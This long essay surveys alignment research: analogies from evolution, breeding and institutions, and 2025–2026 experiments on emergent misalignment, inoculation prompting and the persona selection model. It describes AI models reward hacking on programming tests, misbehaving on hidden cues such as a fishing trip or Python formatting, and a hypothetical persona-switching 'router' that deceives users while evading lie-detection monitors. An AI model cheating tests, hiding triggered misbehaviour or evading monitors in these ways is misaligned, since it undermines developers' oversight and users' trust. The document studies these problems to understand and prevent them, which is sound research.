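Some researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, say their field has no paradigm yet. John Wentworth, for example, has called it "preparadigmatic". Kuhn used similar terms for an immature science in which rival schools disagree about methods and basic assumptions, so researchers spend much of their effort arguing about them.

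People often say that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, has no paradigm yet. Sharkey (2025) argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that the field inherited one from connectionism and computational neuroscience. Its researchers assume that networks represent things and that many units can share one representation. They find out what a unit responds to, or disable it and see what changes, much as neuroscientists do with brains.

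Interpretability research has had something like a small Kuhnian crisis. Researchers hoped that each artificial neuron would stand for one thing, but many responded to several unrelated things. One explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Two neurons can represent three features if each feature has its own direction, 120 degrees from the others. The features interfere with one another, but this does little harm if they are rarely active together. Researchers then adopted sparse dictionary learning, which describes each state of a network as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Sharkey points out that neuroscientists had known about neurons with mixed responses for years and already had the method. Interpretability researchers had compared networks with brains but left out this part of neuroscience, which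 they later needed.

Sharkey thinks the new approach entered its own crisis in 2025. Researchers still had no satisfactory definition of a feature, and a longer list of features would often split one feature into several. Gigerenzer's warning applies here, because features that change with the tool's settings may partly be products of the tool. Sharkey's team is working on an alternative that divides up a network's parameters rather than its activity, though he says it is not yet robust enough to count as a new paradigm.

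Others doubt that interpretability researchers agree on enough to have a paradigm. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the several meanings of "mechanistic" to a divide within the community. In *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, Jang reports that a researcher at a leading conference said people in the field were still asking what an interpretable system is. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* concerns a dispute over whether to judge the work by how well it explains a model or by how much it improves measured safety. Sharkey himself concedes that the field may look pre-paradigmatic to someone who considers it part of machine learning rather than neuroscience.

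Even if he is right about interpretability, alignment may still lack a paradigm. Neuroscientists can find out what a neuron responds to, but they have never needed a standard for whether a brain's aims are acceptable. To have a paradigm in Kuhn's narrower sense, alignment researchers would need a solved problem that others could copy. For example, a team might use an agent's internal activity to predict which requests will make it leak data, correct the fault, and show that the correction also works on kinds of request it wasn't designed on. Other laboratories could then try the same method on other agents and other faults, and agree on what would count as failure.

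## When can animals, evolution or institutions stand in for a trained system?

Alignment researchers have no solution in their own field to copy, so some look for one in nature or society. For example, breeders have made animals tamer, and governments restrain companies that are far more powerful than any single official. Other researchers see human evolution as a warning, because natural selection favors reproduction but produced people who use contraception.

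Nora Ammann has made one of the most careful cases for learning from such systems. She helped found PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a programme that brings specialists from fields such as ecology and linguistics to work with alignment researchers.

### Behaviour that does not depend on inner detail

Ammann argues that intelligent behaviour is a natural phenomenon whose principles apply, at least partly, to any system that shows it, whether it is made of cells, people or computer chips. If so, researchers can learn about an unfamiliar system from one they understand better. She calls this a bet because nobody knows beforehand how many principles carry over. She expects researchers to learn from where a comparison fails as well.

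She cites the biologist Michael Levin, whose group treats intelligence as the ability to reach a goal despite changed circumstances. By that definition, the cells of a growing body are intelligent, since they can often produce normal anatomy after something disturbs their development. Cells and AI agents may both meet this broad definition by getting around obstacles, but knowing that doesn't help anyone work out which goals an agent has.

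Ammann takes her test for a usable comparison from Herbert Simon, one of the authors of the logic program that Miller heard about in 1956. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon pointed out that the electricity in his house came from an early nuclear power station, but that the same equations would describe electricity from coal or a windmill. Ammann draws two conditions from this:

- The source and the target must be functionally equivalent, meaning that they do the same job in relation to their surroundings.
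- The behaviour must arise from how the parts are organised, so that only a few properties of the parts themselves make a difference.

A queue meets both conditions. If requests arrive at random at an average rate λ, and one server handles them at an average rate μ with the usual random variation, the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(μ − λ). If a clerk can handle 10 requests a minute, a request takes one minute on average when 9 arrive each minute, and two minutes when 9.5 arrive. The same is true of an AI agent that works at the same rate, regardless of how either of them thinks. But whether a clerk reports a request that looks fraudulent depends on the clerk's character, training and fear of trouble, so experience with clerks is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

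The second condition is hard to apply to a new system because it requires already knowing whether the system's inner details matter. Ammann's test is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for approving a comparison in advance.

### Alien animals and obedient humans

The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum has no alien animals to study, so in *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* he reasons about them from what natural selection would require. He argues that selection constrains function more than form, because form depends more on the details of the environment. A hunter has to locate its prey, for instance, but it might do so by sight, sound or electric fields. We should therefore be able to predict how aliens behave better than how they look, which is what the students were guessing at when they gave their invented creatures eyes and legs.

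Kershenbaum's argument assumes that alien animals evolved by natural selection. AI agents did not, so reasoning about them in the same way requires a different constraint, which the demands of a task might provide. An agent that completes week-long projects must record what it has done, whether in its own notes or in a customer's file. But we can't infer that it fears death. Animals avoid death because those that didn't left fewer descendants, and an AI agent has no such ancestry.

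Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* relies much less on the animals themselves. Conitzer imagines people who serve ants as a superintelligent AI might serve people, and writes short memoirs for these people. In one, people take satisfaction in killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. In another, people may take only actions that ants can recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony, but they can't develop a treatment for the fungus that is killing it.

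Conitzer wants to show that an AI might have options we lack the concepts to give it sensible instructions about. He cannot give a direct example, because a human author cannot describe an option that no human could think of, so he compares humans with ants. He acknowledges that humans and ants both evolved, that AI did not, and that ants could never have brought about such a situation. These differences matter little, because he uses the comparison only to ask what successful alignment would look like, not how to achieve it. He assumes that an AI could be as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, and his memoirs are not evidence for this.

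### Markets, companies and the law

Ammann uses the market as her example of an institution. More profitable firms tend to grow, even where the profit doesn't serve customers, much as training can favour work that only looks finished. She asks why this problem, known generally as Goodhart's law, doesn't make markets fail completely. She contrasts them with an imaginary economy from the writer Scott Alexander, where one AI-run firm sells mining machines to another and buys its iron to make more, so both firms' profits rise but no person gets anything.

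Part of the answer is presumably that customers spend their own money and can stop buying. Developers can look for an equivalent in training. If they score the customer-database agent by how many requests it marks as resolved, nobody in the process can refuse a bad result. Customers could do so if they were able to reopen a request and this lowered the agent's score.

At the American bank Wells Fargo, managers set demanding sales targets, and staff opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The comparison with a trained model meets Simon's test for the failure but not for the remedy. Crude targets and weak checking can produce the same failure in systems with very different parts. But misconduct on that scale at a company needs many people, any of whom may object or tell a regulator, while a thousand copies of one model might include none that would. A threat model can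 therefore use the case to show how the failure could arise, but not to assume that someone would report it.

Baldi and Segerie extend the comparison to a whole society. They describe how people limit the damage human intelligence can do, through inborn empathy, the example of parents, explicit principles, law, mutual observation and finally the police. They look for a counterpart to each layer in AI safety. Learning from human feedback corresponds to parenting, for example, and a shutdown switch to the death penalty. They suggest exploring any layer without a counterpart, such as rehabilitation.

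The analogy to humans works well as a checklist, but it is weak evidence that any particular layer will be effective. Baldi and Segerie point out that children learn skills and norms together, whereas developers usually train a base model first and align it afterwards. The human layers also depend on one another. For example, parents can teach by approval and disapproval because most children already care about both.

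### From natural selection to learned goals

Arguments about AI risk draw on evolution more than on any other analogy from nature. The best-known argument of this kind comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They conclude that if we build superhuman AI, we will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

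In their analogy, natural selection corresponds to training, and genetic fitness corresponds to the training objective. (Fitness here means roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, including copies passed on by relatives.) Human desires correspond to the goals a model learns. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Over many generations, genes that led to more descendants became more common. No other standard shaped them.
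2. The people who resulted did not want to spread their genes. They wanted things that usually went with doing so, such as sex and sweet food.
3. Technology later separated the two. People invented contraception and artificial sweeteners, and satisfied the desires without the reproductive benefit.
4. A model may likewise learn to pursue things that went with high scores in training, and these may come apart from the objective once it has new options.

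On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave the example of the taste for sugar and fat, which led our ancestors to eat healthily but now leads people to eat Oreos. He concluded that an AI system's helpfulness today probably won't carry over to the future. Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) summarises the core claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as that we can infer little from a mind's origin in evolution or training about what it will want in other circumstances.

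*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, had given the idea a more technical form. A training procedure searches for parameters that score well on a "base objective". It may find a system that itself searches for ways to achieve some aim, which the paper calls the system's "mesa-objective". If pursuing either objective would lead to the same actions in every training situation, the scores are identical and the procedure cannot tell the two apart. Which objective the system ends up with then depends on other things, such as which is simpler to represent. The paper uses people as an example of such a system, with evolution as the search that produced them.

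Evolution is an imperfect stand-in for language model training because early humans had no way to learn about DNA from what they saw and heard. A desire to spread their genes would have required an inborn theory of genetics. Natural selection can only favour variations that exist, and presumably no ancestral human wanted genetic fitness as such. Language models, by contrast, are trained on a lot of text about what people value. Evolution's failure to produce creatures that pursue genetic fitness is therefore weaker evidence about training than it first appears.

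### Separate training runs

Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that people in ancestral and modern environments are like two systems trained on different data, rather than one system before and after release. Evolution produces genes, and each new brain learns for a lifetime from rewards and from its own mistaken predictions. A person who grows up near a sweet shop has therefore had different training from one who grew up on the savannah. On this view, it isn't surprising that the two training runs had different results.

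Defenders of the analogy reply that the inborn taste for sugar has stayed the same since it evolved, but now has different effects because the environment has changed. This is a good but limited answer. Pope is right about brains, but the genes behind their reward systems did move from the old environment to the new one, and the correlation those systems relied on broke.

Some defenders answer the objection by comparing a company to a designer of humans, and a model's training to a human lifetime. Suppose an intelligent designer wanted people to have many descendants, gave them brains that learn from pleasure and pain, and then left them alone for 100,000 years. She would return to find people using condoms to avoid having children. The pleasures and pains correspond to a reward function that the company's engineers wrote. Pope would answer that evolution does not correct a child who is learning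 the wrong lesson, whereas developers can inspect a model partway through training and change what they reward. How far this helps depends on whether developers can recognise the wrong lesson.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that selection and training are very different, but draw a more pessimistic conclusion. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, they compare how much information each process can store. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, or roughly 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Gradient descent, the training method, can adjust billions or trillions of model parameters after every batch of text.

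Some people may be honest even when lying would pay because a genome could not hold a complete guide to when lying is safe, and genes that made people care about honesty served as a simpler substitute. Gradient descent can encode much more of that guide in a model. If this explanation is right, training would be less likely than evolution to produce honesty for its own sake, even in the same circumstances. The explanation is a conjecture about prehistory, but even if it is wrong, showing that evolution differs from training does not show that training is safer. Critics of the analogy also need to say whether each difference makes training safer or more dangerous.

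### Learning within a lifetime

Pope prefers to compare training with how an individual person learns. In an earlier essay, he predicted how an AI system's values relate to its training by giving this comparison about 60 per cent of the weight and evolution about 4 per cent. He later moved much of the weight to results from machine learning.

| | Human evolution | One person's learning | Training a language model |
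|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Which genes are common | Connections in a brain | Parameters |
| What drives the change | Reproductive success | Inborn rewards and mistaken predictions | Mistaken predictions, then scores for replies and tasks |
| How directly it shapes behaviour | Indirectly, through genes that build a learning brain | Directly | Directly |
| Closest match to release | New brains grow up in new surroundings | An adult moves to a new country | A finished model receives new tasks |
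| Available cases | One human species | Billions of people | Many models, which laboratories can retrain |

The third column resembles the fourth more closely than the second does. It also has far more cases, and psychologists can study them as they happen.

People's values seem to have much in common with what they found rewarding as they grew up. Someone who loved the family dog, for example, will probably not want a future without dogs. But people don't usually end up pursuing reward itself. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed a relative. So the lifetime comparison also predicts a gap between what training rewards and what the learner comes to want, but we could partly foresee that gap from the learner's experience.

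However, biology gives parents a great deal of help. A snake with human intelligence would not turn out like a human child merely because a family brought it up. A language model has none of a child's inborn reward circuits, and it has read more than any child could. It is also unclear what in a person's life corresponds to the training objective. It could be the parents' wishes, which children follow only some of the time, or whatever the reward circuits respond to, which people often depart from. Pope himself says he finds lifetime learning much more informative than evolution, but not especially informative.

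### The leap in human abilities

In 2022 Soares also used evolution to argue that an AI system could take a "sharp left turn", in which its abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while the training that made it safe fails to keep up. His precedent was humans, whose brains changed little as they went from stone tools to spacecraft.

Pope attributes the human leap in capability to a peculiarity of evolution, which is that genes don't pass on what an animal learns in its lifetime. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. In most species, nearly all of that learning is lost when the animal dies. Once people could pass even one part in 10,000 of it to their children through culture, knowledge began to accumulate roughly 100,000 times faster than genes could change. The figures are guesses, and the comparison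 assumes that a brain update is worth at least as much as a generation of selection, but the explanation doesn't depend on precise figures.

AI developers don't waste learning on anything like this scale. Pope mentions one method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, that does run one learning process inside another. The inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one, not a billion times, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process.

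Bayes' theorem makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose we start with a 20 per cent chance that learning systems have a general tendency to make such leaps. Soares's argument requires the human leap to be much more likely with that tendency than without it. If the probabilities are 90 per cent with it and 10 per cent without it, seeing the leap raises the chance that the tendency exists to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69 per cent. On Pope's account, culture would have caused the leap in any case, so the probability of the leap is 90 per cent either way and the chance that the tendency exists stays at 20 per cent.

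Pope illustrates his view with a carmaker run by "insane space clowns", whose cars explode because they use landmines as hubcaps. He thinks other carmakers have nothing to learn from it. A defender replied that if such a company had dominated the market, we would have learned something about how carefully people build cars. Both sides have a fair point. Once we know the cause of an accident, we should ask whether that cause is present elsewhere rather than count the accident as a general warning. But we are much less sure why humans leapt ahead than why those cars explode. Chimpanzees and whales also pass on some learned behaviour, so culture alone can't explain the leap.

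An AI agent's forgetting between sessions resembles this loss of learning at death. If copies could read one another's notes, knowledge could accumulate between sessions, much as it did between generations. The gain could be much smaller, though, because the model's parameters already contain much of what people have written. Pope does not rule out rapid progress by other routes, including AI systems doing AI research, but he argues that we should forecast it from evidence about those routes.

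### What experiments on training can distinguish

Both comparisons allow for models that learn the wrong goal, so finding such a model does not favour either. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right end. This resembles the taste for sugar, but also a child learning the wrong rule from too few examples. Putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much less common.

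A better test keeps the rewarded behaviour the same and changes its context. The evolution analogy gives us little idea what difference this would make. If training resembles a person's learning, context should matter a lot, since a child who hits people in a boxing lesson learns something different from one who hits people in the playground. Several experiments from 2025 fit this prediction.

Tan and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on replies that were always in Spanish and always in capital letters. During training, they added an instruction that the model always speaks Spanish. When they removed it after training, the model wrote in English but still in capitals. The instruction had not changed the replies the model learned to imitate, but it already accounted for the Spanish, so the model did not acquire Spanish as a general habit.

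In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks. The model began to misbehave in unrelated situations too, an effect that other researchers had named emergent misalignment. When MacDiarmid's team told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. What the model learned from a reward therefore depended on how its instructions described the rewarded act.

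These results offer limited reassurance, because researchers found the remedy after seeing the problem and knew which unwanted behaviour to name. But the results do suggest that the link between training and learned behaviour is regular enough to study, which counts against the strongest claims that it is unpredictable.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu et al., 2025) compared standard reinforcement learning with a method that resembles natural selection. The method made copies of a language model with small random changes to the parameters, scored each copy, and moved the model towards the changes that had scored well. In a task that rewarded short answers, models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes produced short nonsense, but those trained with the evolutionary method did not. So the training method can affect what a model learns from the same reward. Unlike evolution, though,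 this method altered the model directly instead of altering genes that build a learner.

Both comparisons also assume that a trained system has fairly stable goals. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., 2026) tested a related assumption by giving models the same tasks many times and measuring how much of their error was consistent, as it would be if a model were pursuing the wrong goal, and how much varied between attempts. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of error that varied. Persistent pursuit of a strange goal is therefore a less typical failure for those models, but a system could fail erratically on hard problems and still have a consistent bias where it is competent.

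Yudkowsky and Soares could object that none of these experiments tests their argument, which concerns systems with far greater abilities that could transform their surroundings as thoroughly as people have. They would be right, but this also makes the analogy hard to check before such systems exist. Testing a series of increasingly capable models with similar training might help. Developers could give each model new ways to earn its usual reward without serving the reward's purpose. The evolution analogy would lead us to expect more capable models to misuse these more often. If they misused them equally often or less often, the analogy would have failed at the scale anyone can currently test.

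Few people have tried to find out where else the analogy with evolution holds. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* includes some possible parallels from one contributor. For example, researchers can add the changes from two separate rounds of training to one model and often get a model that can do both tasks, just as an organism with alleles for two unrelated genetic disorders often has both disorders. But the contributor called some of the parallels tenuous, and people chose them after the machine learning results were known, so they are weaker evidence for the analogy than predictions made beforehand would be.

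### Possible goals and probable ones

Human evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce capable minds that pursue others. Because it is a single case, it is much less useful for estimating how often this happens.

Suppose we knew nothing about how often training produces goals that diverge seriously from its objective, and treated every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. If we counted human evolution as one randomly chosen training process that produced such goals, our expected rate would rise from 50 to 67 per cent, but the plausible range would still run from about 16 to 99 per cent. Even this gives human evolution too much weight, because it isn't a random sample of training processes. Adding other species doesn't help much, since the same process produced them all.

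The argument for a high probability therefore needs other support. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that friendship and romantic love stem from conditions peculiar to our ancestors, such as the need for allies in a tribe. They doubt that evolution would produce the same values if it started again from something like a jellyfish. If our values needed such particular causes, a process without those causes is unlikely to produce the same values by chance.

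This is a reasonable argument against hoping that human values will appear automatically. But developers try to instill them by training on human writing and choosing what to reward, and we can't judge how well that works from the fact that our own values could have turned out differently. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves recommend only specific, narrow biological analogies, because gradient descent is so unlike natural selection.

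Selective breeding is a narrower analogy, in which people decide which traits to select. From 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness, and within a few decades many of them sought out human company. *The Selfish Machine* develops this comparison, arguing that selection by foresighted people is a marginal case of Darwinian evolution and need not produce the selfish traits that blind competition does. It adds that this reasoning would not apply to AI systems that escaped supervision and reproduced on their own.

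Breeding is a better match than natural selection for the developer's role, but the comparison becomes weaker as models get better at telling when someone is evaluating them. Belyaev could judge a fox's tameness by putting his hand in its cage because no fox could recognise the test and behave well only until it was over.

Developers can train the same agent repeatedly from the same starting point, which neither evolution nor Belyaev could do. A company could train thirty versions of its customer-database agent with different random choices, then offer each a new way to raise its score by leaking records. If three did so, a company that had started with no idea of the rate would estimate it at about 13 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 4 to 26 per cent. The company could use that estimate in a threat model, but only for similar agents and temptations.

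## Which predicts an AI assistant better, a human character or an alien?

A company can measure how often its agent leaks records only if someone has thought to test for it. To decide what else to test, the company needs some idea of what kind of thing the agent is. Many users treat an AI assistant as a kind of person, while some researchers warn that its humanlike behavior masks something alien. Both views now have versions specific enough to compare with experimental results.

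### The assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic give a detailed account of the assistant as a character. They credit the basic idea to earlier writers.

The account starts with pre-training. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue this story well, a model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Pre-training text is full of people, real and fictional, along with some fictional machines, and the model learns to simulate many of them. These simulated characters are called personas.

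The developer then gives the model a text formatted as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", and has it write the Assistant's lines. According to the persona selection model, post-training refines the model's representation of the Assistant, including its personality, beliefs and aims. The network is roughly like an author, and the Assistant is like a character in its story. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute beliefs and wishes to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with David.

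On this account, a developer who trains a model to give a certain answer to a certain request can predict the wider effects by asking what sort of character would answer that way. The developer should expect the Assistant to become more like that character in general, including when it receives quite different requests.

The rule resembles updating by Bayes' theorem. Suppose a model gives a 99 per cent chance that the Assistant is conscientious and a 1 per cent chance that it is malicious. Suppose also that a conscientious programmer puts a security hole in someone's code one time in a thousand, and a malicious one does so half the time. One example of such code raises the chance of malice to 0.005/(0.005 + 0.00099), or about 83 per cent. But if the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have supplied it equally often, and the example would leave the probabilities unchanged.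 Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that training literally works like this, but the calculation still shows how the effect of training on the same code could depend on what the user asked for.

### Insecure code and its side effects

The best-known evidence comes from Jan Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned models (trained them further) on a small, specialised set of examples in which a user made an ordinary programming request and the assistant replied with insecure code without warning the user. The resulting models also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

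Models in two control groups did not become broadly misaligned. One group was fine-tuned on secure code. The other was fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. The persona rule implies this, since a helpful assistant would write insecure code for a teacher who asked for it.

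Researchers have also looked for the characters inside the models. Marks and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues, who found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active in misaligned versions of the model and responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning four open models on bad examples strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. By adjusting single features, they could make well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, or return misaligned models almost to normal.

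These interventions are good evidence that something like a persona helps cause the behaviour. However, Vetter and colleagues found that training text with a relevant meaning was not enough to produce emergent misalignment. The structure of the responses, or phrasing typical of text written by a model, also mattered. A rule that considers only what sort of person would say something does not account for these features.

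### Changing what an answer implies

If training on an answer changes a model's other behaviour because of what the answer implies about the Assistant, a developer should be able to limit the damage by changing the implication. In inoculation prompting, the developer tries to do this by adding an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaving the instruction out when the model goes into use. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

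The experiment with Spanish and capital letters in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) showed that the method can separate two habits. The paper also tested the method on emergent misalignment by adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training examples of insecure code. The trained model still wrote insecure code, but its wider misbehaviour almost disappeared. The same instruction worked on examples of cheating at tasks. A control instruction that described the assistant as a writer of code, without mentioning errors, did not help.

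Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four other settings, in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. In one setting, they trained a model on programming answers that cheated by hard-coding the result of a visible test. A model whose training prompts included a request for this kind of cheating later cheated less, and wrote correct programs more often, than a model trained on the same answers without the request.

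They also found a way to choose instructions before training. The more strongly an instruction produced the unwanted behaviour in the untrained model, the better it tended to work as an inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat, yet inoculation still worked. Perhaps the instructions made cheating slightly more likely, but not enough for it to appear. The method could also be fragile. In a mathematics task, changing "behave as if" to "respond as if" in an instruction made it much less effective, though it is hard to see how the two phrases imply different characters.

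Anthropic's study of reward hacking (MacDiarmid and colleagues, late 2025) extended these findings to conditions closer to ordinary development. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The researchers first told a model about ways to cheat, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's model development, using reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more common. As described earlier, the model learned to cheat and then misbehaved elsewhere, but telling it that cheating was allowed prevented most of that wider misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid's team also tried correcting a misaligned model with further training on human preferences, but some of the misbehaviour remained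 in particular contexts.

### What the model predicted and what it explained afterwards

Marks and colleagues published their account in February 2026, after all three of these findings, so it explains them but did not predict them. The explanation still has some value, because one short rule covers results that otherwise look unrelated. People who design inoculation prompts also used similar reasoning before the model had a name. Tan and colleagues, for example, proposed that the instruction "explains away" apparent malice. Still, finding a character that fits a known result is easier than predicting the result.

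If training on a few bad answers suggests a bad character, training on a few good ones should suggest a good character. Four months later, *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) provided a better test. It fine-tuned a model that had been trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests, using only two kinds of safety problem, harassment and illegal activity. The model became safer across a representative range of problems, including kinds that the researchers had removed from the training data.

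This is the clearest success for the persona selection model so far, since the researchers used it to decide what to look for. But an AI that had only learned to refuse more often might also look safer on many kinds of request. Distinguishing the two explanations requires knowing which character the AI has acquired, so the same study compared the answers of AIs trained on different ethical principles with the pattern of answers each set of principles should produce.

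### Where a human character is a poor guide

Tan and colleagues trained a model to express unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The answers were harmless, and most people would imagine an eccentric giving them. Yet the model became broadly misaligned, which few people would have predicted from the rule. A control model trained to express popular tastes did not become misaligned. The "malicious, evil" instruction reduced the effect, so Tan and colleagues suggest that the first model had detected malice in the examples.

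That may be right, but it makes the rule harder to apply, because the character the network associates with an answer may differ from the one people imagine. A fair test would first prompt the pre-trained network to continue several descriptions of someone who gives such answers. Researchers could record the traits that appear, fine-tune the model, and see whether the Assistant acquires them. Without that first step, they could choose a character to fit the results after seeing them.

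Dubiński and colleagues found a more serious problem with checking an assistant's character by talking to it. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were safe. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

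The same happened with insecure code. When the fine-tuning data was 80 per cent ordinary helpful conversations and 20 per cent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of general questions. When the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python code, the rate was 22.3 per cent for GPT-4o and 31.2 per cent for GPT-4.1. Like the imaginary agent that leaked records only when the request arrived in a spreadsheet, these models misbehaved largely depending on the format of the request.

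An instruction used for inoculation can itself become a trigger. In one experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, for example naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Models trained on this data gave their name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when the question used a format from the training data. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Seven of the ten gave that name in no more than 1 per cent of replies without the instruction, but the models tested further gave it almost every time when the instruction was present.

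The opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, also brought back the Hitler persona in a substantial share of replies. A person would not react this way, but a network that predicts text might, because the shared words make the new text resemble the old. Dubiński and colleagues call the result "conditional personas", which appear in response to cues that may seem irrelevant. The persona selection model can accommodate this by allowing several characters, but it didn't predict that a fishing trip could be the cue.

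The character may not be stable even when it appears. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new persona will be. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that bad training also damages a model's general ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. If so, an actor who can no longer keep to a part is a better analogy for some misaligned models than a villain is.

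On present evidence, thinking of the assistant as a human character predicts how misbehaviour will spread from one subject to another better than it predicts what triggers it. For the customer-database agent, the company should ask what each training example implies about the assistant, then test the finished agent in the formats those examples used.

### The shoggoth and the operating system

Even a correct account of the Assistant's character might not explain everything the whole system does. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities, which differ in whether anything besides the character has aims.

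The masked shoggoth, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, is at one extreme. On this view, the network has its own aims, which may be impossible to understand in human terms, and it plays the Assistant because doing so serves those aims. The network could abandon the role in a situation unlike those in training. An actor who plays Hamlet also has aims that Hamlet lacks, but people can guess what they might be because the actor is human.

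Marks and colleagues call the view at the other extreme the operating system. On this view, the network is an engine with no goals of its own that runs a simulation, and the Assistant is a person inside that simulation. Post-training may change how the simulation works, or add something like a filter on its output, but it doesn't create a second agent. If this is right, developers who gave the Assistant good aims would not need to worry about a hidden agent behind it.

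Both views are compatible with the experiments on insecure code, because a shoggoth could play a malicious assistant as easily as a helpful one. Marks and colleagues look for evidence in what models write outside conversations. Claude Opus 4.6, given a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, continued the text as if it were part of a programming notebook. Pre-trained models also continue text in this way. This is evidence against an agent that pursues its own aims in everything it writes, but very weak evidence against one that pursues them only when it has something to gain.

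Another test gave a more surprising result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 only had to continue a text written in the user's voice. The text promised that a coin toss would decide between a simple probability problem, which the model tends to prefer, and a program for poisoning a city's water. Heads led to the probability problem, and the model gave heads a probability of 88 per cent and tails 1 per cent. It showed the same tendency across many versions of the text, while the pre-trained network behind it usually gave the two results about equal chances.

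So post-training had affected more than the Assistant's own lines. Supporters of the shoggoth view can conclude that the network itself has acquired preferences, while supporters of the operating system view can reply that the Assistant's traits have spread to the other characters the network simulates. The experiment rules out the idea that a post-trained network is purely a predictor of ordinary text, but it doesn't settle whether there is an agent other than the Assistant.

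Marks and colleagues also discuss behaviour that doesn't look human, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or giving a correct sum and contradicting it a few lines later. They attribute it to the limitations of the author (the language model) rather than to the character (the assistant). For example, an author who thinks that water boils at 50°C cannot write an accurate chemist. This explanation is plausible for simple mistakes, but it could also explain away almost any strange behaviour. It would be more convincing if researchers said beforehand which mistakes should disappear as models improve and then checked.

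### Deception without a deceiver

Between these extremes, Marks and colleagues describe a "router", a simple mechanism that switches between characters. They use it to show how a system could deceive people even though none of its characters is dishonest.

Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies. Or it might usually play Alice but switch to Bob when asked about those Olympics, so that neither character has to lie.

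This example is hypothetical, but it exposes a gap in a common safeguard, monitoring a model for internal signs of lying. Such a monitor might catch the first version but would probably miss the second, because Bob isn't lying. A similar mechanism could try one persona after another and keep whichever holds a user's attention longest, even though none of the personas wants to hold it. The system would then have something like a goal that no interview with the Assistant could reveal. Dubiński and colleagues found conditional personas, which show that models can switch character on a simple cue, but nobody has shown that the switching served a goal.

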